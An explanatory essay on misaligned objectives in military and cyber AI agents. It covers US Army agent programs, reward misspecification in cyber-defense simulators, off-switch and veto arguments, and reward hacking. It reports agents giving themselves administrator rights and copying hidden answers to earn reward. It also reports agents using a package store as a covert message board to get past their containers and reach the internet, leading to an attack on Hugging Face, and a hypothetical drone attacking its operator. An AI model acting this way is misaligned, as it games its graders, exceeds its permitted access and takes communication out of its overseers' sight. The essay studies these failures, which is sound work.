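# Misaligned objectives in AI agents deployed for military and cyber operations

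## Military and cyber AI agents, and the objectives they are given

An AI agent is a system built on a trained model, usually a large language model, that plans and acts over many steps using software tools or machines. For example, an agent searching a network for intruders runs a query, reads the result and chooses the next query, repeating this until it finishes or someone halts it, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. In 2026, armed forces use such agents to hunt for intruders, analyze data and help plan transport, and they are preparing others to act against an enemy with little supervision.

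Engineers train an agent's model rather than writing out its behavior rule by rule, and the training can leave the agent with a goal that differs from the one its operators have in mind. Researchers call this difference misalignment. An agent can be misaligned even if it is highly skilled and no enemy has tampered with it.

### Agents in use and agents on order

The best-documented military agents belong to US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), which runs the Army's defensive and offensive network operations. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, roughly ten people who build and train agents for specific jobs. They started with a handful of roles, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October they had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team, a network defense unit, made up of agents (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). The agents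 practiced in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before the task force let them work on the Army's part of the Defense Department's network.

These agents are in use under close supervision. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads ARCYBER, said on 12 October that a human is in the loop for all of their work, according to MeriTalk (2026). *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that people check the output daily and that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised. Eubank also said that none of the agents had yet strayed, a claim that rests on the command's own checks.

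Project Griffin, the Army's effort to automate network defense, is at an earlier stage. The Army's existing monitoring system, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of about 90 percent, according to Brandon Pugh, principal cyber adviser to the secretary of the Army, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. Griffin is meant to act on what the monitoring finds. Its core, the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON), would take in data from the Army's sensors and order countermeasures through security software that the Army already runs. Lawrence's earlier article, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), lists the requirements. IRON must tell real threats from false alarms and log every action. Administrators must be able to set how confident it has to be before it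 responds, stop its pending higher-tier actions within seconds, and undo commands it has already sent.

More than 100 companies applied. In late October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth a total of $2.6 million (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). Griffin is therefore a prototype in development, and the Army is still working out which actions it will let the agents take.

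ECHOTRIBBLE, the offensive program, is publicly known only as a plan. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept on 19 October, revealed details from documents that ARCYBER had circulated to potential contractors. The tool would move through computer networks by itself, identify targets and "neutralize" them. According to a question-and-answer sheet for vendors, neutralizing a threat can mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it, and offensive missions are the primary focus. The nonprofit that runs the project with the Army asks for a tool that can work with "minimal human oversight."

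Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, traced the program through public records. Companies sent in 65 white papers, five of them presented, and an assessment team picked one bid on 8 October, with the contract still to follow. The Army's slides schedule delivery of a prototype for around 23 November. That date looks optimistic, since the same slides allow about six months for the work and only about six weeks remained after the bid was picked. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), published in October, identified no working tool.

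Military staffs outside the cyber commands also use agents. During Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US operation in the war with Iran, specialists at US Transportation Command built about 33 software tools and bots in two weeks. The command's chief data and AI officer said about half were still in use in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). The officer had earlier described agents that assessed airfields after Spain blocked access.

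There is less public evidence about other states. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in *Off Target* (2026) that China's People's Liberation Army has been looking to integrate language models across its command and intelligence infrastructure. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites a November 2025 assessment by the AI company Anthropic that a Chinese state-sponsored group had jailbroken, or bypassed the safeguards of, its coding agent, Claude Code. Neither account describes a fielded program like Lexington's.

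### From what the commander wants to what the agent does

An instruction passes through several forms before it turns into action, and something can change at each step.

Operator intent is the result that the responsible people want, including the limits they take for granted and do not state. The specified objective is whatever someone writes down for the system, such as an order, a prompt or a scoring rule. In reinforcement learning, engineers turn part of the specified objective into a reward, a number that the system receives for what it has done, and training makes behavior that earns a higher number more likely. The learned objective is the goal that best explains what the trained system does, both during and outside training. Behavior is what the system does, and it is the part that an operator sees. Misalignment here means a difference between the learned objective and operator intent.

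When engineers say that an agent has learned a goal, they mean that assuming it seeks that goal predicts its behavior better than the alternatives do. The word "goal" does not imply that the agent wishes or feels anything. Unlike the order or the reward, the learned objective cannot be looked up in a settings file.

In a hypothetical case modeled on the kind of work that Griffin is to do, a brigade wants to remove intruders from its network while its own people keep working. The staff write, "Isolate compromised machines quickly and leave healthy ones alone." Engineers turn this instruction into a score for training an agent on a simulated network. The agent earns one point whenever a security alert stops and loses one point whenever it cuts off a healthy machine.

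In the simulation, only infected machines raise alerts. An agent that aims to remove intruders therefore takes the same actions and earns the same points as one that aims to stop alerts, and training favors neither goal. Suppose the agent learns the goal of stopping alerts.

Then the brigade moves its headquarters overnight. Hundreds of healthy machines connect from new places and set off false alarms. An agent with the intended goal would examine them and leave them running, but this one isolates them to end the alerts, even when its own analysis marks them as healthy. The score included a penalty for isolating healthy machines, but no healthy machine in the simulation ever raised an alert, so the agent was never penalized for isolating one that did.

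The staff's sentence was reasonable, and a human technician would have filled in what it left out. Much of the worry about ECHOTRIBBLE is whether its agents would do the same. In Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, asked of the agents: "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" His example was an agent that, on its way to the target, takes down a US water utility that an adversary has used as a staging point. No planner would order that, but planners might not think to forbid it. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, compared the agents with a 19-year-old Marine corporal, whom commanders trust with live rounds partly because he knows enough about the world to see that there are things he shouldn't do. Marcellino thinks current public AI technology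 lacks that knowledge. The alert-silencing agent suggests a further difficulty, since it could know that a machine is healthy and still cut it off.

When a military agent runs on a commercial language model, both the company that trained the model and the military shape the agent's objectives. CNAS notes that since late 2024 a growing share of progress in leading models has come from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The company chose the rewards for that training. The military adds its instructions later, as prompts and tool permissions, when the model already has learned tendencies. "Retraining" an agent can mean changing the model's parameters or only rewriting its instructions, and rewriting the instructions may leave the learned objective unchanged.

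### Misalignment, unreliability and tampering

Automated military systems failed with deadly results long before any of them learned a goal. In 1991, a software timing error made a Patriot air-defense battery miss an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. CNAS treats both as failures of reliability. Engineers had written the Patriot's software as explicit rules, so they could later trace where the system departed from its design. Decades of investment in testing and verification followed, with reasonably good results for conventional software. A neural network has no such rules to trace, because its behavior comes from the combined effect of up to trillions of learned numbers.

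Tampering, in which an enemy changes what the system does, is a separate problem. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, raised it when he described Griffin to industry. He said that if the Army's agents are vulnerable and adversaries attack them, the agents will leave the Army more exposed than before.

All three can look alike from outside. If the brigade's agent cuts off a healthy supply server, it may have misread a sensor, which is unreliability. An enemy may have planted false data to make the server look infected. Or the agent may have read everything correctly and cut the server off because that ended an alert, which is misalignment. A better sensor fixes the first problem and tighter security fixes the second, but neither fixes the third. CNAS acknowledges that the categories overlap in practice, since a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one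 and many of the same tools help to detect both. But misalignment can arise in ordinary training without any adversary.

CNAS gives three reasons for treating misalignment as a distinct problem, and they are not equally strong.

First, greater capability can make a misaligned objective more harmful. Upgrading a targeting system helps if it picks wrong targets because of poor perception, but if it has learned to pursue the wrong targets, the same upgrade helps it find more of them. A more capable version of the brigade's agent might discover that it can end alerts by switching off the sensors. Greater capability does not always worsen behavior, and CNAS itself reports that some later models from OpenAI and Anthropic were more capable than their predecessors and misbehaved less.

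Tests can also miss a wrong objective, because it may produce correct behavior under every condition the testers set up. The brigade's agent would pass any test in which only infected machines raise alerts. The more closely a test resembles the training, the less the brigade can learn from a pass about what the agent will do after the headquarters moves. This seems the most secure of the three reasons, since it assumes nothing about how clever or deceptive the agent is. The problem is especially serious for armed forces, because their opponents try to create conditions that nobody rehearsed.

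The last reason is that errors from misalignment compound. Suppose a logistics program makes 10,000 decisions, each wrong by one crate. If the errors are randomly too high or too low, they largely cancel, and the total is typically off by about 100 crates, the square root of 10,000. If every error favors the same depot, the total is off by 10,000. An ordinary software fault can also produce errors in one direction, so this alone does not distinguish misalignment. CNAS adds that a misaligned system is more likely to resist correction, which an ordinary fault never does. When CNAS wrote in March 2026, the worst recorded misbehavior came from experiments, some of them contrived. That became less reassuring in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

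### "Imperfect alignment" and the case for speed

On 12 January 2026 the Pentagon launched an AI Acceleration Strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented as the way to an "AI-first" force. One of its seven flagship projects, Agent Network, is to develop and test agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The department wrote in the strategy, as CNAS quotes it, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

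The sentence compares two expected losses, each calculated as the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would cause. The first is the loss from delaying deployment if an opponent fields fast agents first, and the second is the loss from deploying early if the military's own agents pursue the wrong objective. The department judges the expected loss from delay to be larger.

There is a serious case for that judgment. Earlier in 2026 the Army asked leading technology companies how it should respond if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous cyberattacks at once, and AFCEA, the armed forces communications association, traces Project Griffin to that exercise. A human analyst who works through alerts one by one has no good response to an attack on that scale. Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, a deputy chief of staff of the Army, said in TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber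 jobs* that the Army defends its network at human speed while its adversaries operate at machine speed. Pugh argues that hostile users will take up the technology whatever rules the United States adopts, so the rules would restrain only the defenders. On 18 November two senators, one from each party, also warned the White House that defenses were not keeping pace with AI-enabled threats (*US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences*, 2026). Their letter asked for faster deployment of defensive AI tools and for strong security standards for autonomous agents.

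The reported gains are large. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. An agent that the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force built alongside the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, its team lead said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Both figures come from people responsible for the programs. But even if the real gains are a fraction of those reported, waiting does harm, including intrusions that nobody had time to notice. CNAS, whose paper urges readers to take alignment seriously, calls the urgency of US policy appropriate.

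Saying that one risk outweighs another requires an estimate of both, but CNAS finds few robust signals of whether existing alignment work is sufficient. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute, argues that agents are changing cyber operations faster than the means of deploying them responsibly can develop, and calls the result a control deficit. Speed also leaves people less time to catch errors. CNAS expects pressure to loosen restrictions to grow as agents improve, because a more capable agent can do more with wider access. Eubank already speaks of gradually reducing the guardrails as the agents learn.

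The comparison may also differ between agents. IRON's requirements call for a log entry that would show if it had isolated the wrong server and a command to reverse the action, so a wrong objective might cause the Army only a brief disruption. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would work on other people's networks and, according to Help Net Security's account of the plans, report back as little as possible. Operators could set attack triggers beforehand, but they would have far less chance to notice that an agent was pursuing a different objective, or to call it back.

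## How an order becomes a reward, and what is lost

Somebody has to write down what an agent is for before it can defend or attack networks, and nobody manages to write down everything they want. Commanders leave out part of what they intend when they put it into words, and engineers lose more when they turn those words into a numerical reward.

### Orders and their unstated limits

The US Army calls its approach to orders mission command. A commander states the task, its purpose and the desired end state, and leaves the method to the subordinate, who can see things that headquarters cannot.

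An order works only because the commander and the subordinate take many limits for granted. A lieutenant with orders to hold a bridge until dawn knows not to fire on refugees who cross it, and to call headquarters if the enemy surrenders at midnight. She learned this from training, the law of war and months of working for the same captain. A commander could try to spell out the limits for an agent, but the list would be very long, and nobody would think of some limits until the case arose. A partial list might even do harm if the agent treats whatever is missing from it as permitted.

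Some limits come from the wider campaign rather than from common sense. Suppose an ECHOTRIBBLE agent, free to disable a threat temporarily or delete it, reaches a server that relays orders to enemy units. Deleting the server is the surest way to complete the mission. But intelligence officers may be reading its traffic, or negotiators may need the enemy's command to be able to order a ceasefire. An agent with only the local goal has no reason to prefer the temporary option. A human operator might not know about the intelligence officers either, since armed forces keep such things secret from their own people, but an experienced one would probably ask before destroying such a valuable server.

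Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, uses the term interpretive divergence for an agent's understanding of a command coming apart from what the operator meant. Sahoo is mostly concerned with enemies who bring this about, for instance by planting false intelligence so that an agent reads a genuine order in the wrong light. The same gap can open with no enemy involved. The proposed remedy is a test before deployment, in which operators write sample instructions along with their intended meanings and a red team (people playing the adversary) supplies misleading contexts. Evaluators then rate the distance d between each intended meaning and the agent's reading of it, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and compute an Interpretive Alignment Score:

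IAS = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

No one has yet tried this on a real system, and the paper's demonstration is an invented drone mission. The average can hide serious misreadings. An agent that misreads every order slightly (d = 0.05) scores 0.95, and so does one that understands 95 orders out of 100 perfectly and gets five completely wrong. A commander would much rather have the first agent. The test also requires someone to write down the intended meanings, and that person will probably leave out the same things the order left out.

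A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, so it may infer some of the unstated limits that a lieutenant would. An agent trained only by reinforcement learning starts without this knowledge. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates et al., 2026), which reports on a workshop of 25 specialists, describes this as an advantage, because attackers often exploit the assumptions of a system's designers. It also means that the agent learns an unstated limit only if engineers build it into the reward or the simulation. In the paper's example, an agent trained without simulated users going about their work may learn to defend a network while seriously disrupting its normal traffic.

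### What happens when the reward covers only part

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that a reward covering most of what the operator wants can still fall far short of giving the operator most of the benefit.

In this model, the state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each feature the operator cares about. The operator's utility U rises with each feature. Resources are limited, so the state must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each feature. The reward depends on only J of the features, with J smaller than L, and the agent raises that reward as far as the constraint allows.

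If the agent settles on a final state, every feature outside the reward must be at its lowest possible value. Suppose one such feature were above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature that does earn reward. This would increase the reward, so the state could not have been final.

A small hypothetical network illustrates the effect on the operator. It divides ten units of computing capacity between scanning for intruders and ordinary work. The value of each use is the square root of the units it gets, so each extra unit adds less than the last. The brigade starts with 2 units on scanning and 8 on work, for a total value of 1.41 + 2.83 = 4.24. It then installs an agent rewarded only for scanning. As the agent shifts capacity to scanning, the total value first rises to 4.47 at five units each, so a trial that ended there would have counted as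 a success. The value then falls to 3.16, well below where it started, once scanning has taken all ten units.

In this network the loss stops at 3.16 because work cannot go below zero, but in other cases it can be far worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that the operator's utility ends up below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad. This holds if every feature has diminishing returns and some further technical requirements are met. The second condition is that at least one feature missing from the reward can fall far enough.

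The theorem holds whatever algorithm the agent uses, but it is less general than that sounds. Because C rises with every feature, the model assumes from the start that all the features compete for the same resources. On a real network, some of them improve together, since removing an intruder usually helps people get their work done. The agent in the model also never stops optimizing, whereas real agents give up, run out of time or finish the task. The theorem therefore describes where hard optimization of an incomplete reward leads, but it is little help in predicting how far any particular agent will get.

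The paper offers two remedies. One is to have the agent leave unchanged every feature that the reward omits. In the model this works perfectly, because any gain in reward is then a gain for the operator. The paper concedes that in practice it is hard to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to keep changing the reward. At each moment the operator rewards the features with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of resource. In the ten-unit network, scanning is the more sensitive feature until each side has five units, at which point the operator should change the reward. This improves the outcome at every step if the agent wastes nothing and does not change the world too quickly for people to react. The second condition is a problem for the Army, which wants agents largely because people cannot keep up. The agent must also not prevent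 the operator from changing the reward.

### A hundred hosts and one wrong price

A reward can include everything that matters and still give something the wrong weight. Suppose a defense agent guards 100 hosts (computers on a network). The operator loses 10 units of value an hour for each host an intruder controls. The agent can isolate a host by cutting it off from the network. An intruder cannot take an isolated host, but the host's users cannot work, so the operator loses 4 units an hour for each one. An intruder compromises each connected host with probability p, and the agent knows p exactly.

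Leaving a host connected therefore carries an average penalty of 10p an hour, compared with 4 for isolating it, so the operator should isolate a host only if p exceeds 0.4.

The engineers penalize the agent 1 point for a compromised host and 0.1 for an isolated one. Dividing all the penalties by ten would have been harmless, since only their ratio affects the best decision, but that would have made the isolation penalty 0.4. The engineers may have counted only the lost working time of the person at the keyboard, which accounts for 1 of the original 4 points, and left out the units in the field who depend on that person's work. With these penalties, the agent isolates a host once p exceeds 0.1.

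| Probability of compromise, p | Hourly cost if all 100 stay connected | Hourly cost if all 100 are isolated | Operator's best choice | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 400 | Connect | Connect |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | Connect | Isolate |
| 0.5 | 500 | 400 | Isolate | Isolate |

In peacetime, with p at 0.05, the agent does what the operator would want, so a test under those conditions would find nothing wrong. When the threat rises and p reaches 0.2, the agent isolates all 100 hosts, at a cost of 400 an hour instead of 200. An enemy can therefore cut users off from the whole network without compromising many machines.

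An exercise built around a massive attack, with p at 0.5, would also miss the fault, because isolating everything is then correct. The agent goes wrong only when p is between 0.1 and 0.4, and the waste is greatest just above 0.1, where isolation costs 400 an hour and staying connected costs little more than 100. To find the fault, testers would have to try moderate threats and compare the agent's choices with the operator's real costs. If they measured its performance in reward points, it would look flawless at every threat level, because it maximizes those points correctly.

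### Reward design in cyber-defense simulators

Real rewards for cyber defense contain the same kinds of weights. Most of the published experiments use simulators, in which a defending "blue" agent faces a scripted "red" attacker. The best known is CybORG, the basis of a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say they know of no defender in production that learned how to respond to attacks through reinforcement learning, so nearly all the evidence that such a defender could work comes from simulators.

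In the second challenge, CAGE 2, the agent protects 13 hosts in separate zones for users, enterprise servers and operations. For each turn that the attacker has administrator access, the agent loses 0.1 points for an ordinary host and 1 point for a server. It loses 10 points when the attacker disrupts the operational server, the main target. It also loses 1 point for restoring a machine to a clean state, because that interrupts whoever is using it.

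Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, changed the size of these penalties. They trained 15 agents from scratch for each version and scored them all on the original scale. Dividing every penalty by ten keeps their ratios the same, so the best strategy doesn't change. But against an attacker that had to explore the network, the average score over 100 steps fell from −17.0 to −43.7. Against an attacker that already knew the layout, there was no significant difference. So even a reward that expresses the designers' preferences exactly can produce a much worse defender if its scale makes learning harder.

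Designers must also choose how often to give a reward. A dense reward has penalties and bonuses for many states and actions, so the agent gets constant feedback. A sparse reward gives points in only one or two situations. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared the two. The team scored all the agents by the number of compromised machines, including those that the attacker took and lost again within a single step, because agents with different rewards cannot be fairly compared by the reward they earn.

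The first comparison used Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator, with networks of 2 to 50 machines. The team trained 25 agents for each setting and ran each for 1,000 episodes. One sparse reward gave agents a point when no machine was compromised and took one away when all were. Those agents averaged 2.00 compromised machines, compared with 6.21 for agents with a typical dense reward. The worst agents averaged 10.29. Their reward was also sparse, but it only took away a point when the whole network was compromised, and that signal disappears as the defense improves.

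The results in CAGE 2 were more mixed. The team used MiniCAGE, a faster version with the same network and rules. The sparse-reward agents earned a point whenever the attacker held no machine beyond its foothold among the user machines.

| Average per 100-step episode | Sparse reward | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Attacker's privileged access to the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
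| Attacker's privileged access to enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Attacker's privileged access to user hosts | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Restores of enterprise hosts | 3.01 | 57.36 |
| Restores of user hosts | 62.93 | 16.31 |

The standard reward led agents to leave user machines in the attacker's hands and fight the attacker for control of the enterprise servers. Bates and colleagues trace this to the size of the penalties. An agent loses 1 point for restoring a machine, the same as for letting the attacker keep a user machine for ten steps, so cleaning user machines hardly seems worthwhile. But the attacker has to pass through those machines to reach anything important. The designers had based each machine's penalty on its own importance and had not accounted for its position on the attacker's route.

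Bates and colleagues regard the sparse agents as better aligned with what defenders want, and most rows of the table seem to support this. But compared with the standard agents, the sparse agents let the attacker disrupt the operational server about nine times as often, and their worst results were worse. A commander whose air defenses depended on that server might well choose the standard agent. The count of compromised machines gives every machine equal weight, so it also measures only part of what an operator wants.

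The reward also omits the disruption that the defender causes. The paper's abstract says that agents with sparse rewards use costly actions sparingly, and in MiniCAGE they did restore fewer machines overall, 66 per episode against 86. But in Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, agents with the same kind of reward restored a machine on all 100 steps, because the reward did not penalize restoring. This is very close to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts for a feature outside the reward.

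Assigning a penalty to everything is also difficult, because someone has to choose the values. Yawning Titan's default reward subtracts 10 points for isolating a machine, ten times the penalty for a compromised one, and Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for the values. This is the opposite of the mistake in the 100-host example. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) used a language model, Claude Sonnet, to write the rewards from a description of the simulator and a baseline from human experts. A model may well suggest penalties that people forget, but it can't determine how much a server matters to a particular commander unless someone supplies that information.

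Sometimes even the designers' description of the reward is incomplete. In CAGE 4, the latest of these challenges, a team of agents defends a larger network. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator deducts one point for every restore, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the challenge's documentation. This penalty made up 41.4 percent of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two defenders that other researchers use for comparison.

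The simulator also deducts points for restores that it never carries out because the agent is still busy with an earlier action. Both defenders normally check for this. When the team switched off the check in the other defender, H-MARL Expert, its score fell by 145.98 points an episode, more than its usual total loss of about 131, even though the actions carried out on the simulated network were identical. Anyone comparing the two scores would have concluded that the version without the check was far worse at protecting the network.

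### The drone that attacked its operator

If nobody can write a complete reward, operators need to be able to step in when an agent goes wrong. A story from 2023 suggested that an agent might use force to stop them. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on whether it could attack. In his account, the drone attacked the operator when the operator refused permission. When its trainers took points away for attacking the operator, it attacked the communications tower that the operator used to reach it.

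Many news outlets reported this as a real test. Hamilton then told the Society that he had misspoken. He said the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation, though he considered the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved.

Even as a thought experiment, the story needs assumptions that are usually left out of retellings. The drone must be able to keep earning points once the operator is gone, so the absence of a "no" must count as permission. If the weapon fires only after a "yes", killing the operator earns no points. The drone must also be able to discover that attacking the operator raises its score, either from having done so in training or by planning well enough to work it out. I find the second half of the story more convincing than the first, because it describes a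 common way of repairing rewards.

 The trainers put a price on one forbidden act and left the next one free.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, gives the general argument. Take an agent that treats its objective as settled, and suppose that people can override it. If full success is worth X to the agent, an override costs it an amount D, and people override with probability q, then in simplified form it can expect

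X − qD

Anything that lowers q raises this figure, whatever the objective is and even if the agent has no hostility to people. The agent does need a practical way to lower q, and attacking the operator is rarely the easiest. It could instead do as people ask so that they seldom intervene, make itself indispensable, or influence their decisions. Sahoo describes a related failure called correction absorption, in which an agent formally accepts a correction but barely changes course. In the hypothetical drone mission, one drone acknowledges an order to disregard a false target but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere.

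Clark argues that an agent with a benevolent objective may still have a reason to harm the people who can override it. An agent whose objective is human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but those people are a tiny part of humanity. If ten officers can override an agent that serves ten million people, even the total loss of the officers' welfare lowers its objective by only one part in a million. This calculation assumes that welfare adds up across people, that the harm stays with the officers, and that the agent sees no value in being corrected.

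The last assumption matters most. An earlier paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), shows what happens without it. The paper studies an agent that tries to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the agent is deciding whether to isolate a supply server. It puts a 70 percent probability on this being worth 10 to the commander and 30 percent on its being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the commander always decides correctly, asking her first is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because she approves the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. In general, if U is the action's value to the person, asking is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than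 the better of acting and switching off.

But if the commander decides wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 7 − 13e, and it remains the better choice as long as e is below about 46 percent. If the agent is instead 98 percent sure that the isolation is good, acting at once is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so the agent should ask only if e is below about 4 percent. An agent that is completely sure gains nothing by asking even a perfect commander, and does worse by asking one who sometimes makes mistakes.

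The two arguments are therefore compatible. Clark says so too, noting that an agent that is really uncertain of its objective prefers to defer if its uncertainty is well calibrated and the person is rational enough. Clark's argument also requires an agent with consistent preferences over all outcomes, so it does not cover designs that deliberately leave some preferences incomplete. It shows only that a veto makes the agent worse off, not how much worse off, or how many real systems treat their objectives as settled, which Clark calls contested.

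Suppose p is 0.2 for the 100-host agent, and a staff officer starts reconnecting the hosts it has isolated. If the agent treats the 0.1 penalty for isolation as final, the officer's action only lowers its score. If it treats the penalty as the engineers' best estimate of the harm isolation does to the brigade, her action is evidence that the true figure is higher, and the agent has a reason to leave the hosts connected.

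## Reward hacking by cyber agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers never intended, for instance by copying the answer to a problem it should have solved. The agents in the cyber-defense simulators isolated or restored too many machines, but they stayed within the game as its designers had set it up, while an agent that hacks its reward goes outside it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for a way to pass a cybersecurity test.

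### How training strengthens an unintended route

Training can reinforce only what an agent does, so reward hacking begins when an agent happens upon an exploit by chance. Suppose an agent in training gets a task that nobody can complete as intended because a file is missing. In 990 of its 1,000 attempts, it keeps to the permitted tools and fails. In the other ten, it searches the system it runs on, and in two of those it finds the answer and submits it. The grader checks only whether the answer is correct, so these two attempts earn 1 point each and the other 998 earn nothing.

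Policy-gradient methods, a common way to train agents, can compare each attempt's score with the average, here 0.002 points. They make the actions in an attempt more likely if it scored above the average and less likely if it scored below, in proportion to the difference. The two successful searches contribute 2 × 0.998 and the eight failed ones −8 × 0.002, a total of +1.98. The 990 attempts that kept to the permitted tools contribute −990 × 0.002, or −1.98. The agent will therefore search slightly more often in the next round, which produces more illicit successes and makes searching even more likely.

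On a solvable task, the same calculation shows that training discourages searching. If half of the 990 ordinary attempts succeed, the average rises to 0.497. Searching still works only twice in ten attempts, so its total is 2 × 0.503 − 8 × 0.497, or −2.97. An agent that can tell when it is stuck may therefore learn to do the work as asked while that succeeds and to look beyond the permitted tools when it fails. Testers who used only solvable tasks would never see it look beyond those tools.

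Persistence makes the accident more likely. If each step of a search has a one in a thousand chance of finding an illicit route, an agent will find one about 10 percent of the time in 100 steps and about 95 percent of the time in 3,000 steps. Developers want agents that keep trying, because hard problems take many attempts, but they can't easily get that persistence without also giving the agents more chances to cheat.

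A grader that gave the two illicit answers no points would have broken the cycle, because every attempt would have scored zero and training would not have changed the agent. But such a grader would have to check how the agent got each answer, which is much harder than checking whether the answer is right.

Reward hacking occurred in the training of the models that later attacked Hugging Face, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. One agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and observing the outputs. It found a way to access the hidden copy itself, submitted an exact duplicate and received a positive reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed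 the time directly. It also received a positive reward.

OpenAI did not intend to create an impossible task. It tries to repair broken tasks, but it runs so many that faulty software and small configuration errors keep breaking more of them. It also concedes that reward hacking is hard to distinguish from legitimate problem-solving, since users sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut.

### A test of finding unintended routes

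That boundary is especially hard to draw in cyber work. Exploiting a vulnerability means making a program do something its designers never intended, so training an agent to attack software rewards it for ignoring how the software is meant to be used. The agent should do this only within its scope, which is the set of targets, systems and actions it is authorized to touch or take. But the limits of that scope are written in the instructions, not built into the machines. The agent's test environment is also software and has its own vulnerabilities.

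ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI was running in July, measures this skill. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (*ExploitGym*, 2026) built it from 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in a browser engine and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In each task the agent receives a vulnerable program and an input that triggers the flaw, and must develop a working attack from them. To prove that the attack works, the agent has to capture a "flag", a secret value that the program's security should protect. To succeed, it must also have used the specified vulnerability, which a judge, itself an AI agent, checks by reading the record of the run.

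The judge lowers the scores considerably by counting only flags captured through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, of which 120 counted, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, of which 157 counted. When a flag didn't count, the agent had usually found a more useful flaw near the specified one. Less often, it had concluded that the specified flaw was useless and looked for another way in.

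Wang and colleagues call this an important signal of capability, and a human tester who did the same might be praised. The agents disobeyed an instruction about method but still attacked the target they were permitted to attack. But a grader that checked only for flags would have recorded 90 of GPT-5.5's detours as successes, and training on those grades would have reinforced them.

Some ExploitGym tasks may have no solution. A flaw that crashes a program does not always let an attacker take control of it, and Wang and colleagues do not know of a working attack for some of the tasks.

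### From a missing file to seven hundred attackers

OpenAI ran its agents in isolated containers with no direct route to the internet, but the agents could fetch software from a package store inside the company's network. On 8 May, during training, an agent got a spreadsheet task that referred to web documents it could not open. It kept looking for a solution for a long time, and tried and failed to get out through the package store.

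Four days later, an agent in another training run was missing a protein database file. It left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. OpenAI had given the agents access to the store for another purpose, so they could post there without breaking in. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

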